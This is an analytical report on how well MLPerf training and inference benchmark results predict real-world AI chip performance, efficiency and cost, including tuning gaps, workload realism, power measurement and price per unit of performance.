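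For some inference systems, an auditor also reruns the tests. Under *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022), the auditor gets remote access for at least four hours and can choose any of the submitted benchmarks. By convention, a difference of more than 2% is material. To check for stored answers, the auditor can ask the submitter to damage the model slightly, for instance by removing a layer. A system without stored answers should then give bad answers at about the same speed. Submitters must also show that their software can optimize other models, perhaps by running the same model with different dimensions.

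The committee's work is confidential, so it is hard to tell how often these checks change a result. *Congratulations!!! MLPerf Inference v1.0 results are live*, an announcement to participants, reports over 2,000 results submitted and 1,994 published, but doesn't explain the difference.

Dell (2022) credits better hyperparameters for both its updated two-server speech recognition result in Training v1.1 and its later, unverified rerun on one server. The new hyperparameters made the single server 37% faster with no change of hardware.

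### How closely other companies match a vendor's results

A score that only the chip maker could reach would be a poor guide for customers, but partner results seem reassuring. NAND Research's *MLPerf Inference 6.0* reports that nine AMD partners, including Cisco, Dell and Oracle, got within 4% of AMD's own results. Results on NVIDIA's L40S chip were similarly close. In Inference v4.0, Dell's best four-GPU L40S results on a language model and an image generator were between 1.9% and 5.2% ahead of the next best company's.

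The agreement is weak evidence about ordinary use, because partners often run the vendor's code. AMD provides containers, which package a program with all the software it needs. For Inference v6.1 it also published model weights already converted to a smaller number format, according to AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf*. Oracle and AMD worked together on Oracle's Flux.1 entry in Training v6.0. Nine companies running the same code on the same chip can show that the score doesn't depend on one carefully chosen server, but not what speed a customer would reach with different code or a different model. Partners can also withdraw disappointing results, which makes the agreement look closer than it is.

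Reproduction guides have the same limitation. In their guide for v6.0, Arunachalam and colleagues list the times users should expect:

| Chip | Benchmark | Expected minutes | Submitted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | Llama 2 70B | 8.5 | 8.27 |
| MI350X | Llama 2 70B | 10 | 10.25 |
| MI355X | Llama 3.1 8B | 87 | 86.84 |
| MI350X | Llama 3.1 8B | 110 | 109.76 |
| MI325X | Flux.1 | 92.5 | 92.36 |

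All five are within 3%, but they are AMD's own estimates for its own code. The guide also misstates the MI355X's normal throughput on Llama 3.1 8B as about 30.7 samples per second, while the log it reproduces shows 35.6. A customer who reached 30.7 could think the system was working properly, even though a typical run at that rate would take 100 minutes instead of 86.

### Tests by outsiders

The most detailed outside test of training speed is *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (December 2024), for which Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis spent five months comparing AMD's MI300X with two NVIDIA chips. To measure what an average user would get, they wrote generic versions of the models in PyTorch, a popular programming framework. They considered MLPerf a good proxy for training speed but complained that submitters often "min-maxed" their configurations in ways an average user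 would not.

The first test was matrix multiplication. The MI300X has a theoretical peak of 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 32% more than the H100 or H200. In the test it reached about 620 trillion, while the NVIDIA chips reached about 720 trillion. The MI300X was 14% slower even with a custom software build from an AMD engineer.

The researchers then measured training throughput on single servers with four models: a small GPT model, Llama 3 8B, a four-layer section of Llama 3 70B, and Mistral 7B. They used public software for the NVIDIA chips and several versions for AMD's. In 16-bit training, the ranking depended on the version:

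| AMD software | MI300X compared with the H100 and H200 |
|---|---|
| Public release | Slower on all four models |
| Custom build, November 25 | Slower on all four models |
| Development build, December 21 | Faster on both Llama models, slower on the small GPT model, slightly slower than the H100 on Mistral 7B |

With the November build, the NVIDIA chips were more than 2.5 times as fast as the MI300X on models such as Mistral 7B, whose type of attention AMD's software did not yet fully support. The December build nearly closed that gap, so the MI300X's speed on Mistral 7B must have at least about doubled in 26 days. A benchmark entry using the December build would have shown the MI300X ahead on Llama, but a customer with the public release could not have reproduced that result.

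The test involved some tuning. AMD's engineers fixed bugs and supplied custom builds, so an ordinary customer would have gotten worse results at the time. Patel and colleagues also measured throughput without checking how much data the models needed to converge, and they used larger batches on AMD's chips, which they say slightly favored AMD. AMD also helped with SemiAnalysis' *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* by checking that the researchers had turned on the right settings.

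The 2024 results are a poor guide to AMD's current software. The custom build took about five hours to compile, whereas the v6.0 containers are ready to download. The 2024 results are better evidence of how large the gap can be when a chip's software is immature.

Testing without the vendors' help can also make chips hard to compare. Cerebras claimed an inference speed more than twice that of NVIDIA's Blackwell, based on measurements by the company Artificial Analysis. IEEE Spectrum points out that Artificial Analysis sends requests to different providers without controlling how they run the model, so the chips may not have been doing the same work.

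A cleaner approach would be to run one benchmark with and without tuning. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Benchmark Overview* includes MLPerf's Llama 3.1 405B test and defines a baseline category for "out-of-the-box" performance. In this category, vendors can make only limited changes to the code, and only if it won't otherwise run on their system. The supplied code uses NVIDIA's software, though, so even this baseline may favor NVIDIA.

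### How large the gap is

The comparisons so far fall into two groups. Each number below is the faster speed divided by the slower one.

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AMD's v6.0 entries and its guide | 1.00–1.03 |
| AMD and its partners, Inference v6.0 | up to 1.04 |
| Dell and the next best company, L40S | 1.02–1.05 |
| Dell's server with new and old hyperparameters | 1.37 |
| AMD's Flux.1 software after and before optimization | 1.45 |
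| MI300X on Mistral 7B, December and November builds | about 2 or more |

The ratios in the first three rows are small because both sides had well-tuned software. The last three are closer to the difference between a tuned system and an ordinary one. They imply that a user without the improvements would get roughly 50–73% of the tuned speed. This gap is larger than is typical, since companies tend to write about their larger improvements. It is probably smaller for a popular model on an NVIDIA chip, because NVIDIA's public software worked well without special help in the 2024 test.

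Buyers who plan to use public software should expect lower performance than the MLPerf score. A small company that rents eight GPUs to train its own model has little reason to write kernels for that model.

Companies that train frontier models can justify far more engineering than those training on a few GPUs. Patel and colleagues put modern frontier training clusters at 100,000 GPUs or more. A 5% speedup is worth 5,000 extra GPUs on a cluster of 100,000, but less than half a GPU on a system of eight. They also report that most frontier laboratories were already training in FP8 in 2024, while FP8 training on AMD's chips still required custom software.

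A frontier laboratory might get more performance from its chips than an MLPerf entry does, because it can design a model to suit them. It might also get less, because it keeps changing its models, while the engineers behind an MLPerf entry can work on the same one for several rounds. Tuned results are still a better starting point than tests of default software for estimating what frontier laboratories achieve.

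### When tuning cancels out

A forecaster who needs only the rate of improvement can ignore the gap if it stays the same size. Suppose a typical user gets a certain share of the tuned speed on each chip. Then

*typical gain = tuned gain × (share on new chip ÷ share on old chip)*

The table applies this to Vera Rubin's average gain of 1.63 over the GB300. The shares are invented.

| Share on old chip | Share on new chip | Typical gain |
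|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 1.63 |
| 80% | 60% | 1.22 |
| 60% | 80% | 2.17 |

The case in the second row is most likely soon after a launch, when the vendor's engineers have learned to use the new chip but the public software does not yet use it as well. The case in the third row could occur when a company's public software improves a lot between generations, as AMD's seems to have done since 2024.

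Tuning can also fail to cancel out in a comparison when one result uses a new number format. Many customers may not want to train their own models in FP4, and for them AMD's 3.5-fold gain on Llama 2 70B could be as low as 2.94-fold.

The best MLPerf scores can improve faster than typical ones. AIwire (2025) reports that the median score on Llama 2 70B inference doubled in a year while the best score rose 3.3-fold, so the ratio of best to median grew by 65%. Newer chips must account for part of this increase, and larger systems may also have contributed, so tuning explains only some of it. A forecast for typical users should still start from the median if the chips and system sizes are comparable.

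A change in the gap between tuned and typical speed affects the annual rate of improvement less when it is spread over a longer period. If typical users went from 90% of the tuned speed to 70% in one year, a 1.7-fold gain in tuned speed would be a 1.32-fold gain for them. If the same decline took five years, with tuned speed still growing 1.7-fold a year, their average annual gain would be 1.62-fold.

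## Comparing MLPerf workloads with frontier training and serving

Even a perfectly tuned MLPerf result shows only how fast a chip runs the benchmark's models. Frontier companies train newer models, for weeks instead of minutes, and increasingly run reinforcement learning and agentic workloads. Anyone who uses MLPerf to forecast chip performance for these companies has to assume that a chip's advantage on the benchmark carries over to their workloads.

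### How old the models are

The table gives the time between each large language model's release and its first official training results. The last column is the model's age in its final round, or in v6.1 for the two models still in use.

| Model | Released | First results | Lag | Latest age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | v3.0, June 2023 | 37 months | 54 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | v5.0, June 2025 | 11 months | 23 months |
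| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | v6.0, June 2026 | 18 months | 23 months |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | v6.1, November 2026 | 9 months | 9 months |

The lag has shrunk a lot since GPT-3, though not steadily. It can't shrink much further, because the model freeze and the review together take at least about five and a half months under the rules of the v4.0 period.

Models also age while in the suite. Qwen3.5 appears only in the reinforcement learning test, so the largest pretraining result in v6.1 still comes from a model that was almost two years old.

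The true lag behind the frontier is longer, because MLCommons requires a model that every submitter can download, which excludes most of the leading companies' models. The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months. If the gap were six months, Qwen3.5 would match the best closed models from about 15 months before v6.1.

A model's age is only a rough guide to how well it represents current work. When MLCommons chose Llama 3.1 405B, its task force judged that the model best represented state-of-the-art pretraining. But Llama 3.1 is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token. In MLCommons's June 2026 announcement, working group co-chair Shriya Rishab said that all the major new generative models of the previous two years were sparse, most of them mixture-of-experts models. If so, developers had already moved to sparse models when the Llama benchmark first appeared.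 DeepSeek-V3 was older than Llama 3.1 had been when it entered MLPerf, but it was closer to what companies were training.

### How small the benchmark is

DeepSeek's full pretraining run took thousands of times as much computing as the benchmark. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 therefore took about 2.67 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek used NVIDIA's H800, a Hopper chip with slower links than the H100.

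| Benchmark system | Minutes | GPU-hours | Full pretraining ÷ benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 | 276 | 9,700 |
| 2,048 GB300 | 5.54 | 189 | 14,100 |
| 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | 137 | 19,500 |
| 1,024 Vera Rubin | 4.14 | 71 | 37,700 |

These ratios exaggerate the difference in work because the benchmark chips are much faster than an H800. Blackwell was three times as fast as Hopper on Llama 3.1 405B, and the GB300 was 1.42 times as fast as the GB200 on DeepSeek-V3, for a combined speedup of 4.3 times over Hopper. Fine-tuning results suggest a speedup of 5.4 times. With those factors, full pretraining would take 490,000 to 620,000 GB300-hours, or 20 to 25 days on the 1,024 GPUs used in the benchmark run. That is roughly 3,600 to 4,500 times as long as the benchmark run.

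A short benchmark can still represent a full training run if it samples a typical part of that run, and MLCommons (2026) tried to ensure this. In early tests, the model sent far too many tokens to some experts for about half of the benchmark, a phase that would end almost immediately in a full run. The task force therefore adjusted the starting model for 50 steps beforehand, so that tokens are balanced across experts for more than 98% of the timed run. The benchmark also requires batches of at least 15,360 samples, the largest size DeepSeek used. At 4,096 tokens per sample, that is about 63 million tokens per step.

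Llama 3.1 405B also starts from a trained model, but for a different reason. MLCommons first tried a version it had trained on 32 billion tokens, but the results varied too much from run to run. The starting point hardly affects the speed of each step in a dense model, since every token needs the same arithmetic whatever the parameter values.

### What a run of minutes leaves out

Hardware failures are the biggest omission from MLPerf. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. This is about one every three hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an interruption every half hour, while CoreWeave's two-minute benchmark run, which used 276 GPU-hours, had about a 0.5% chance of one.

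To limit the damage, engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can restart. A rough estimate of the time lost is

*share of time lost = s ÷ c + (c ÷ 2 + r) ÷ m*

Here *c* is the time between checkpoints, *s* is the pause to save one, *r* is the time to restart and *m* is the average time between failures. The formula uses *c* ÷ 2 because a failure destroys, on average, half an interval's work. As an invented example, suppose a team saves every 10 minutes, each save takes 15 seconds and a restart takes five minutes. At Meta's failure rate, the team would lose about 8% of its time on 16,384 GPUs and 35% on 100,000. The larger cluster would need faster restarts or a way to continue without the failed GPU.

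Failures affect a hardware trend only if the share of time lost to them changes. If that share rose from 8% to 15% between two generations, a 1.63-fold benchmark gain would shrink to 1.51-fold in practice. But a faster chip can also reduce the loss. If one Vera Rubin GPU does the work of two GB300s and fails no more often than one GB300, a job of a given size would have half as many failures, a benefit that MLPerf doesn't measure.

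Sustained load also causes gradual performance losses. Over several weeks, some GPUs run hot and slow down, and the rest have to wait for them at every training step. An MLPerf submitter with a ten-minute job can avoid slow GPUs by choosing servers that are working well.

Attention arithmetic per token grows with context length. MLCommons used 8,192-token samples for Llama 3.1 405B, while the newer DeepSeek-V3 benchmark uses samples half as long, so it is less demanding in this respect. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide. These dimensions imply that attention adds about 4% to the model's other arithmetic at 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072. A chip with especially fast attention would therefore gain more in a long-context training stage than on these benchmarks.

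The mix of training data also stays the same throughout the benchmark. Both large pretraining tests use C4, a cleaned collection of English web text, whereas developers typically change the mix of web text, code and mathematics during a full run. Changing the mix should have little effect on the training speed of a dense model, but it may matter more for a mixture-of-experts model, because a new mix can overload different experts. DeepSeek also increased its batch size during training, and the benchmark covers only the large-batch part of such a run.

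### The reinforcement learning benchmark

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. MLPerf had no reinforcement learning test between MiniGo's last appearance in November 2022 and v6.1 in November 2026. Reasoning models became common in those four years, so the nine-month lag for Qwen3.5 understates how late MLPerf was to cover the method.

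The new benchmark trains Qwen3.5 397B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) explains, GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, scores them and compares each score with the rest of the group:

*advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Training then makes the correct answer more likely. If all four are correct, there is no difference in score to learn from, even though generating them took just as long.

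The benchmark tests inference and training together. Its score is time to train, and the timed run evidently includes generation, since NVIDIA submitted results with two different inference programs and Google's Ironwood entry generated code while it trained. The workload is also less regular than in pretraining because some answers are much longer than others.

How the two halves fit together can matter as much as the chip. In on-policy training, every answer comes from the current version of the model, so generation and training have to take turns. Allowing answers from one version earlier lets them overlap. NVIDIA lists GRPO speeds for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s:

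| GPUs | Answers from | Seconds per step | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Current version | 134 | 12.1 |
| 512 | Current version | 111 | 7.24 |
| 512 | One version earlier | 64.1 | 12.8 |

Overlapping answer generation with training made each step 1.73 times as fast on the same 512 GPUs, a larger gain than the 1.4-fold speedup from replacing GB300s with Vera Rubin in v6.1. Doubling the number of GPUs without overlap made each step only 1.21 times as fast, an efficiency of 60%. Training on older answers can make learning less efficient, however, so total training time may fall by less than step time. A comparison of two reinforcement learning entries therefore depends on whether both use answers of the same age, which can be checked in the submitted code.

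The best Qwen3.5 run used 178 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000, about 560 times as many, or perhaps 75 to 95 times as many after allowing for the benchmark's faster chips. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but this benchmark is much closer in size to a real run than the pretraining benchmark is. The gap may be growing. *Predictable GRPO* cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.

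A single GRPO run is also simpler than the process companies use to finish training a model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a training guide, describes several stages that combine automatically checked rewards, human feedback and guidance from a panel of specialized teacher models. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning*, another guide, judge models run on separate groups of chips, so a slow judge could leave the training chips idle.

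Ten minutes is also too short to show that training stays stable. On NVIDIA's *Qwen3.5* page, long-run stability is a separate stage of software support. A model is "functionally ready" once an initial run works from start to finish, but it is validated for long runs only when its rewards improve reliably over a full-length run.

### How realistic the inference requests are

Most requests in the older inference suite are unrelated to one another. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the DeepSeek-R1 prompts as coming from five data sets of mathematics, general questions and code. Those subjects are reasonable for a reasoning model, but each prompt is a single question. The Qwen3-VL test is closer to a company's actual work because, according to NVIDIA, it uses 48,289 samples from Shopify's product catalogue.

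An AI agent sends a growing history of its work with every request. In an Endpoints session that grows steadily from 30,000 tokens to 200,000 over 300 responses, the server receives 34.5 million input tokens, nearly all of them repeats. A system that stores its earlier calculations needs to process only the new ones:

| Repeated tokens found in storage | Input tokens processed |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5 million |
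| 95% | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 0.54 million |
| All | 0.2 million |

Going from 95% to 99% cuts the input processing by a factor of 3.5 with no change of chip.

The key-value cache, which stores calculations for earlier tokens, takes up much more memory in some models than in others. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 68 gigabytes for a 131,072-token history in 16-bit numbers, nearly a quarter of a GB300's 288 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3 needs only about 9 gigabytes because it compresses the stored data. Extra memory on a new chip could therefore help a service running Llama 3.1 405B far more than one running DeepSeek-V3.

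In *CHUNDER*, Lemphers, Twelftree and colleagues (2026) describe million-token contexts as increasingly critical for industry, but report that support for them in open models has depended heavily on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. They run Qwen3 at that length on AMD chips. Until such software is widely available, AMD's strong scores on short requests are poor evidence of how well its chips would handle million-token requests.

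Tool calls add waiting time that faster chips can't remove. An agent may stop to run a program or search a database, during which the server can either keep the agent's history in memory or discard it. If tools take 40% of a task's time and the model takes the other 60%, making the model 3.7 times as fast makes the whole task only 1.8 times as fast. The chip can serve other users while the tools run, so its capacity may still increase by a factor close to 3.7.

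NVIDIA describes the Endpoints workload as a mix of reasoning, tool calls and responses, and Koparkar reports that the test checks whether agents still complete their tasks correctly. It therefore represents agent workloads much better than the older scenarios do. Real traffic is more varied, however. A cloud company may serve several models to chat users and agents, with more demand in the afternoon than at night. If average demand is half of peak demand, a system sized for the peak averages half its benchmark throughput over the day.

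### Whether the gains carry over

The case for using MLPerf anyway is that old and new language models spend most of their time on the same operations: multiplying matrices, reading memory and moving data between chips. A chip that does all of these 1.5 times as fast should run almost any model about 1.5 times as fast.

Comparing chips by their MLPerf results works well when the new chip is a modest update. For example, Nebius entered eight-GPU systems with NVIDIA's B200 and B300 in Inference v6.0, so the two chips can be compared with the same submitter, round and system size.

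| Model | Scenario | B200, tokens per second | B300, tokens per second | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Server | 51,693 | 60,413 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Offline | 58,582 | 69,319 | 1.18 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Server | 87,444 | 100,437 | 1.15 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Offline | 85,921 | 106,885 | 1.24 |

Any one of these four results would have predicted the others to within about 8%, even though the models differ greatly in size.

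MLPerf results are a less reliable guide to frontier workloads when a new generation improves some parts of the system more than others. Vera Rubin was 1.4 to 2.0 times as fast as the GB300 in training and 1.75 to 3.74 times as fast in the v6.1 inference comparisons. Its advantage also depends on how fast each user needs an answer. Combining the v6.1 gains from GB200 to GB300 and from GB300 to Vera Rubin makes Vera Rubin 2.3 to 2.9 times as fast as the GB200 on DeepSeek-R1. CoreWeave tested the same model across a range of response speeds and found that the advantage per GPU peaked at nearly 10 times. CoreWeave sells access to these chips and has a reason to emphasize the peak, but MLPerf's few fixed latency limits could easily miss it.

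Software gains can vary even more. In Training v6.0, NVIDIA found that merging operations and replaying recorded steps made DeepSeek-V3 a little over 8% faster and gpt-oss 20B 93% faster. Small models have many short operations, so the overhead of launching each one takes up more of the run. The speedup a small benchmark gets from a software update on the same chip is therefore a poor guide to the speedup a frontier laboratory would get from that update.

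Rankings between companies are even less stable. HardverFokusz.hu reports that in Inference v6.1, NVIDIA's GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B among systems with 8 and 72 GPUs, while AMD's platform beat the GB200 on Llama 2 70B. The NVIDIA chips were different, so this isn't a strict reversal, but a buyer's favorite would depend on which model they looked at.

The best check would compare a benchmark with a full training run of the same model, which is roughly possible for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens in 30.84 million H100-hours, or 506,000 tokens per GPU-hour. In Training v5.0, the Hopper system finished the benchmark in about 56.4 minutes with 2,560 GPUs. If it needed as much data as the smaller-batch reference runs, it processed 1.07 million tokens per GPU-hour, 2.1 times Meta's rate.

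Much of that difference probably comes from number formats, since Meta trained mainly in 16 bits and Hopper chips can do eight-bit arithmetic twice as fast. The benchmark also had an extra year of software work and no long-context stage, and Meta lost some time to failures. So the benchmark speed would have poorly predicted how long Meta's run took. It could still have predicted the gain from a new chip, if the same differences applied to both generations. Testing that would require two full runs of similar models on different chips.

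The seven training benchmarks in v6.1 give some idea of how far off a prediction for a new workload could be. Vera Rubin's average gain across them is 1.56. If they were a random sample of AI training workloads, a 95% prediction range for an eighth would be about 1.1 to 2.1. The range is only a guide, because the benchmarks aren't a random sample and NVIDIA rounds the gains, but it is much wider than the uncertainty from noise in the scores.

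Knowing what a company trains narrows the range. Suppose pretraining speeds up by 2.0, as DeepSeek-V3 did, and reinforcement learning by 1.4, as Qwen3.5 did. Then

*total gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − r) ÷ 2.0 + r ÷ 1.4)*

where *r* is the share of time that reinforcement learning took on the old chips. With the 3.6% implied by the DeepSeek figures, the gain is 1.97. If reinforcement learning takes half the time, it is 1.65. The Qwen3.5 comparison used only 64 GPUs of each type, so the gain on a large cluster could be different. On these numbers, though, a company that moved half its training time to reinforcement learning would lose about a third of the benefit it expected from the pretraining result.

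## Adding energy and price to the speed results

A chip can become faster by drawing more power, or by containing more silicon and costing more. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* credits the GB300's lead over the GB200 partly to a higher power ceiling, which lets the GPU sustain its peak performance. The estimate of 1.6 to 1.9 times a year is therefore a gain per GPU, and the gain per watt or per dollar could be quite different:

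*gain per watt = speed ratio ÷ power ratio*

*gain per dollar = speed ratio ÷ price ratio*

Each ratio is the new chip's value divided by the old chip's. A chip that is 1.7 times as fast as the old one and draws 1.7 times as much power is no more energy-efficient. MLPerf has few power measurements and no prices.

### How MLPerf measures power

MLPerf added optional power measurements to the inference suite with v1.0 in April 2021. AnandTech's *MLPerf Inference v1.0* explains that the official power figure covers the whole system, including storage and losses in power delivery. In one example, a server with five Qualcomm accelerators averaged 598 watts while answering 1,777.9 queries per second. A watt is one joule per second, so the server answered 2.97 queries per joule.

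*MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for measuring power. For datacenter inference, a second computer starts the benchmark and records readings from an approved power analyzer. An initial run finds the peak current and voltage so that the analyzer can use a narrower, more accurate range in later runs. Measurement lasts at least 60 seconds, so shorter workloads are repeated to reach that minimum.

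Attaching analyzers to thousands of training servers is impractical, so submitters use their own monitoring systems. MLPerf adds up the energy used by the servers and network switches over the timed run, and submitters may estimate the switches' share. Energy figures for training are therefore less precise than those for inference.

Neither method counts separate storage servers or the building's cooling equipment. They do count the fans inside an air-cooled server, so comparing an old air-cooled system with a new liquid-cooled one can overstate the efficiency gain. A chip's rated power isn't a good substitute for a measurement. Tschand and colleagues warn that ratings often greatly exceed actual use.

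Few companies submit power results. MLCommons (2021) counted 864 power results in the first round that allowed them, but most came from one company, KRAI, according to AnandTech. MLCommons (2025) highlights power entries from Fujitsu and GATEOverflow in Inference v5.0.

Lenovo was the only company to measure power in Training v5.0. IEEE Spectrum reports that Lenovo's system used 6.11 gigajoules to fine-tune a language model on two Blackwell GPUs, but the intended unit was probably megajoules. Eight GB300s later finished the fine-tuning benchmark in 5.6 minutes, so two would need about 22 minutes. Using 6.11 gigajoules in that time would require 4.5 megawatts, or 1.5 megawatts if Lenovo's system took three times as long. Two GPUs can't draw that much power, whereas 6.11 megajoules would imply a plausible few kilowatts.

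MLPerf does not report prices because, according to Mattson and colleagues, neither cost nor power could serve as a common scale for rented, purchased and preproduction systems. In the first two training rounds, MLPerf offered an optional "cloud scale" figure for rented systems. It combined the number of host processors, the amount of memory, and the number and type of accelerators, and closely tracked cost at three major cloud companies.

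### Trends in measured efficiency

Tschand and colleagues analyzed 1,841 power results from 60 systems. Of these, 590 were for datacenter inference, 792 for edge inference (on devices and smaller servers outside datacenters), 447 for tiny devices and only 12 for training. The table shows how much efficiency improved from each benchmark's starting point.

| Category | Benchmark | Efficiency gain |
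|---|---|---|
| Datacenter | GPT-J and Llama 2 | over 100 |
| Edge | BERT and RNN-T | up to 4 |
| Edge | ResNet | about 1.5 |
| Tiny | ResNet | over 1,000 |
| Tiny | Three others | 79–596 |

The datacenter gain took about a year, which is far too fast to be a hardware trend. A weak first entry could explain much of it. The gain for GPT-J, a small language model, could also come from a change of unit. MLPerf switched its score from samples per second to tokens per second in v4.1, and a typical sample has about 69 tokens. Comparing the two scores without converting them would therefore show a roughly 69-fold gain even if performance hadn't changed. Tschand and colleagues describe a conversion when they compare energy use between models, but not for this trend.

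Their same-hardware comparison is more useful. They matched datacenter offline entries from consecutive rounds that had the same host processor and the same type and number of accelerators. Efficiency improved in 89% of cases, and in 18% of cases it improved by more than 50%. Software therefore accounts for some of the efficiency gain between rounds, as it does for speed. The 89% is probably higher than ordinary owners would see, because submitters can withdraw disappointing results.

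Speed and efficiency can also change separately. One edge system became 1.28 times as efficient at running ResNet over four rounds with almost no change in speed, an improvement that a trend based on speed would have missed. Successive versions of another company's chip improved much more on BERT, reaching 1.72 times the performance at 0.38 times the power. Those figures imply a 4.5-fold efficiency gain, though Tschand and colleagues give it as 4-fold, and the results are unverified.

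Efficiency comparisons also require matching accuracy targets. On BERT, systems that kept 99.9% of the reference accuracy were on average half as efficient as those that kept 99%. The stricter target originally required 16-bit numbers. Once newer chips could meet it with FP8, an 8-bit format, efficiency at the stricter target rose to about 85% of efficiency at the easier one.

In the training results for Llama 2 70B, using 64 times as many accelerators cut the training time by 93% and raised energy use 3.8-fold. Chip-minutes rose about 4.5-fold (64 × 0.07), so average power per accelerator fell by roughly 15%, perhaps because the chips spent more time waiting for one another. Estimating energy from chip-minutes would therefore have somewhat overstated the larger system's energy use.

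### Vera Rubin and GB300 on Kimi K3

MLPerf Endpoints tests a service at many levels of demand. Koparkar reports that in recent results from this benchmark, Vera Rubin delivers more than ten times the throughput per watt of the GB300 on Kimi K3. The table shows the calculation from the published figures.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 | 21.3 |
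| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 | 18.7 |
| Kilowatts | 100.89 | 60 | 1.68 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 36.8 | 11.1 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 | 28.1 |
| Kilowatts per GPU | 3.15 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The comparison requires at least 50 tokens per second for each user. To meet that requirement, the GB300 system handled only one request per GPU, while Vera Rubin handled 32. The GB300 ran very inefficiently with so few requests. If the comparison had allowed slower responses, the GB300 could have served more users, and the ratio would probably have been smaller.

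Even at 50 tokens per second, the ratio depends on which points the submitter measured. The GB300 point was at 56.2 tokens per second. If the system could have served 72 users at exactly 50, and throughput were proportional to users multiplied by speed, GB300 throughput would have been about 2,950 tokens per second. Vera Rubin's advantage per kilowatt would then fall from 11.1 to 8.3 times.

The comparison also depends on how response speed is defined. Under the definition in MLCommons' checker, Vera Rubin's speed was 40.4 tokens per second and the GB300's was 46.1. Both are below the minimum of 50, so the comparison would need different data points.

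Vera Rubin's advantage over the GB300 is very different in other tests. The first row below comes from NVIDIA's summary of Inference v6.1, and the last comes from NVIDIA's account of AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions.

| Test | Required speed for each user | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Inference v6.1, best case | Varies by benchmark | 3.7 in throughput |
| Endpoints, Kimi K3 | 50 tokens per second | 11.1 per kilowatt |
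| AgentX, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 160 tokens per second | up to 30 per megawatt |

The models differ, so response speed explains only part of the spread, but the ratio should generally grow as the required speed approaches the older chip's limit. Beyond that limit, the older chip has no valid result, so the ratio is meaningless. An AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page gives a range of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt across Kimi K3 and two other models, so the headline figure comes from the top of that range.

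NVIDIA's power figures are also ambiguous. The company describes them as "provisioned power", meaning power set aside for the system, in the text but as "operating power" in a footnote. The two could differ substantially. If Vera Rubin drew 20% less than its allocation while GB300 drew all of its own, Vera Rubin's advantage would be 13.9 times.

Applying the 2.5-fold power ratio to training would be a mistake. Combined with the 1.94-fold speedup on DeepSeek-V3, it would make Vera Rubin more than 20% less energy-efficient than its predecessor. NVIDIA would be unlikely to launch such a product, so the ratio more likely reflects different loads on the two systems or how NVIDIA allocated power to them. Measuring the power both systems use during training would settle the question, and would be more useful to forecasters than another record time.

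The Vera Rubin result (identifier 1.0.1.kimi-k3.agentic_combined.1p) was still awaiting verification on November 16, 2026, so readers should check its status on the Endpoints results site before using the 11-fold figure.

### Converting speed into performance per dollar

A rental price is the easiest way to add cost, because it already includes the chip, the server, the building and usually the electricity. Suppose a GB300 rented for $3.00 an hour in November 2025 and a Vera Rubin GPU for $4.20 in November 2026. These prices are invented. Using the estimated speed gain of 1.68 for that year,

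*gain per dollar = 1.68 ÷ (4.20 ÷ 3.00) = 1.20*

A 68% gain per GPU becomes a 20% gain per dollar. This is the right calculation for a trend because it compares what customers could get at each date.

A buyer choosing between the two chips should compare their prices on the same day. If the GB300's price had fallen to $2.40 by November 2026, Vera Rubin would cost 1.75 times as much. Vera Rubin trained 1.63 times as fast on average in the same round, so it would do 7% less work per dollar than the GB300, even though performance per dollar had improved over the year.

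An hourly price can be calculated from published token costs and throughput. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports that a GB200 processed 4,579 tokens per second in August 2026, at a cost of $0.11 per million tokens. That is 16.5 million tokens an hour, for about $1.81. Vera Rubin was 2.3 to 2.9 times as fast as the GB200 on DeepSeek-R1, so on that model it would be cheaper per token at any hourly cost below about $4.20, and perhaps up to $5.30.

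The $1.81 is based on hourly rates that SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* takes from a model of the total cost of ownership, so it is not necessarily what a customer would pay. A small customer renting a few GPUs would probably pay more, since the cloud company needs a profit. Either ownership costs or rental prices can be used to measure a trend, provided both dates use the same one.

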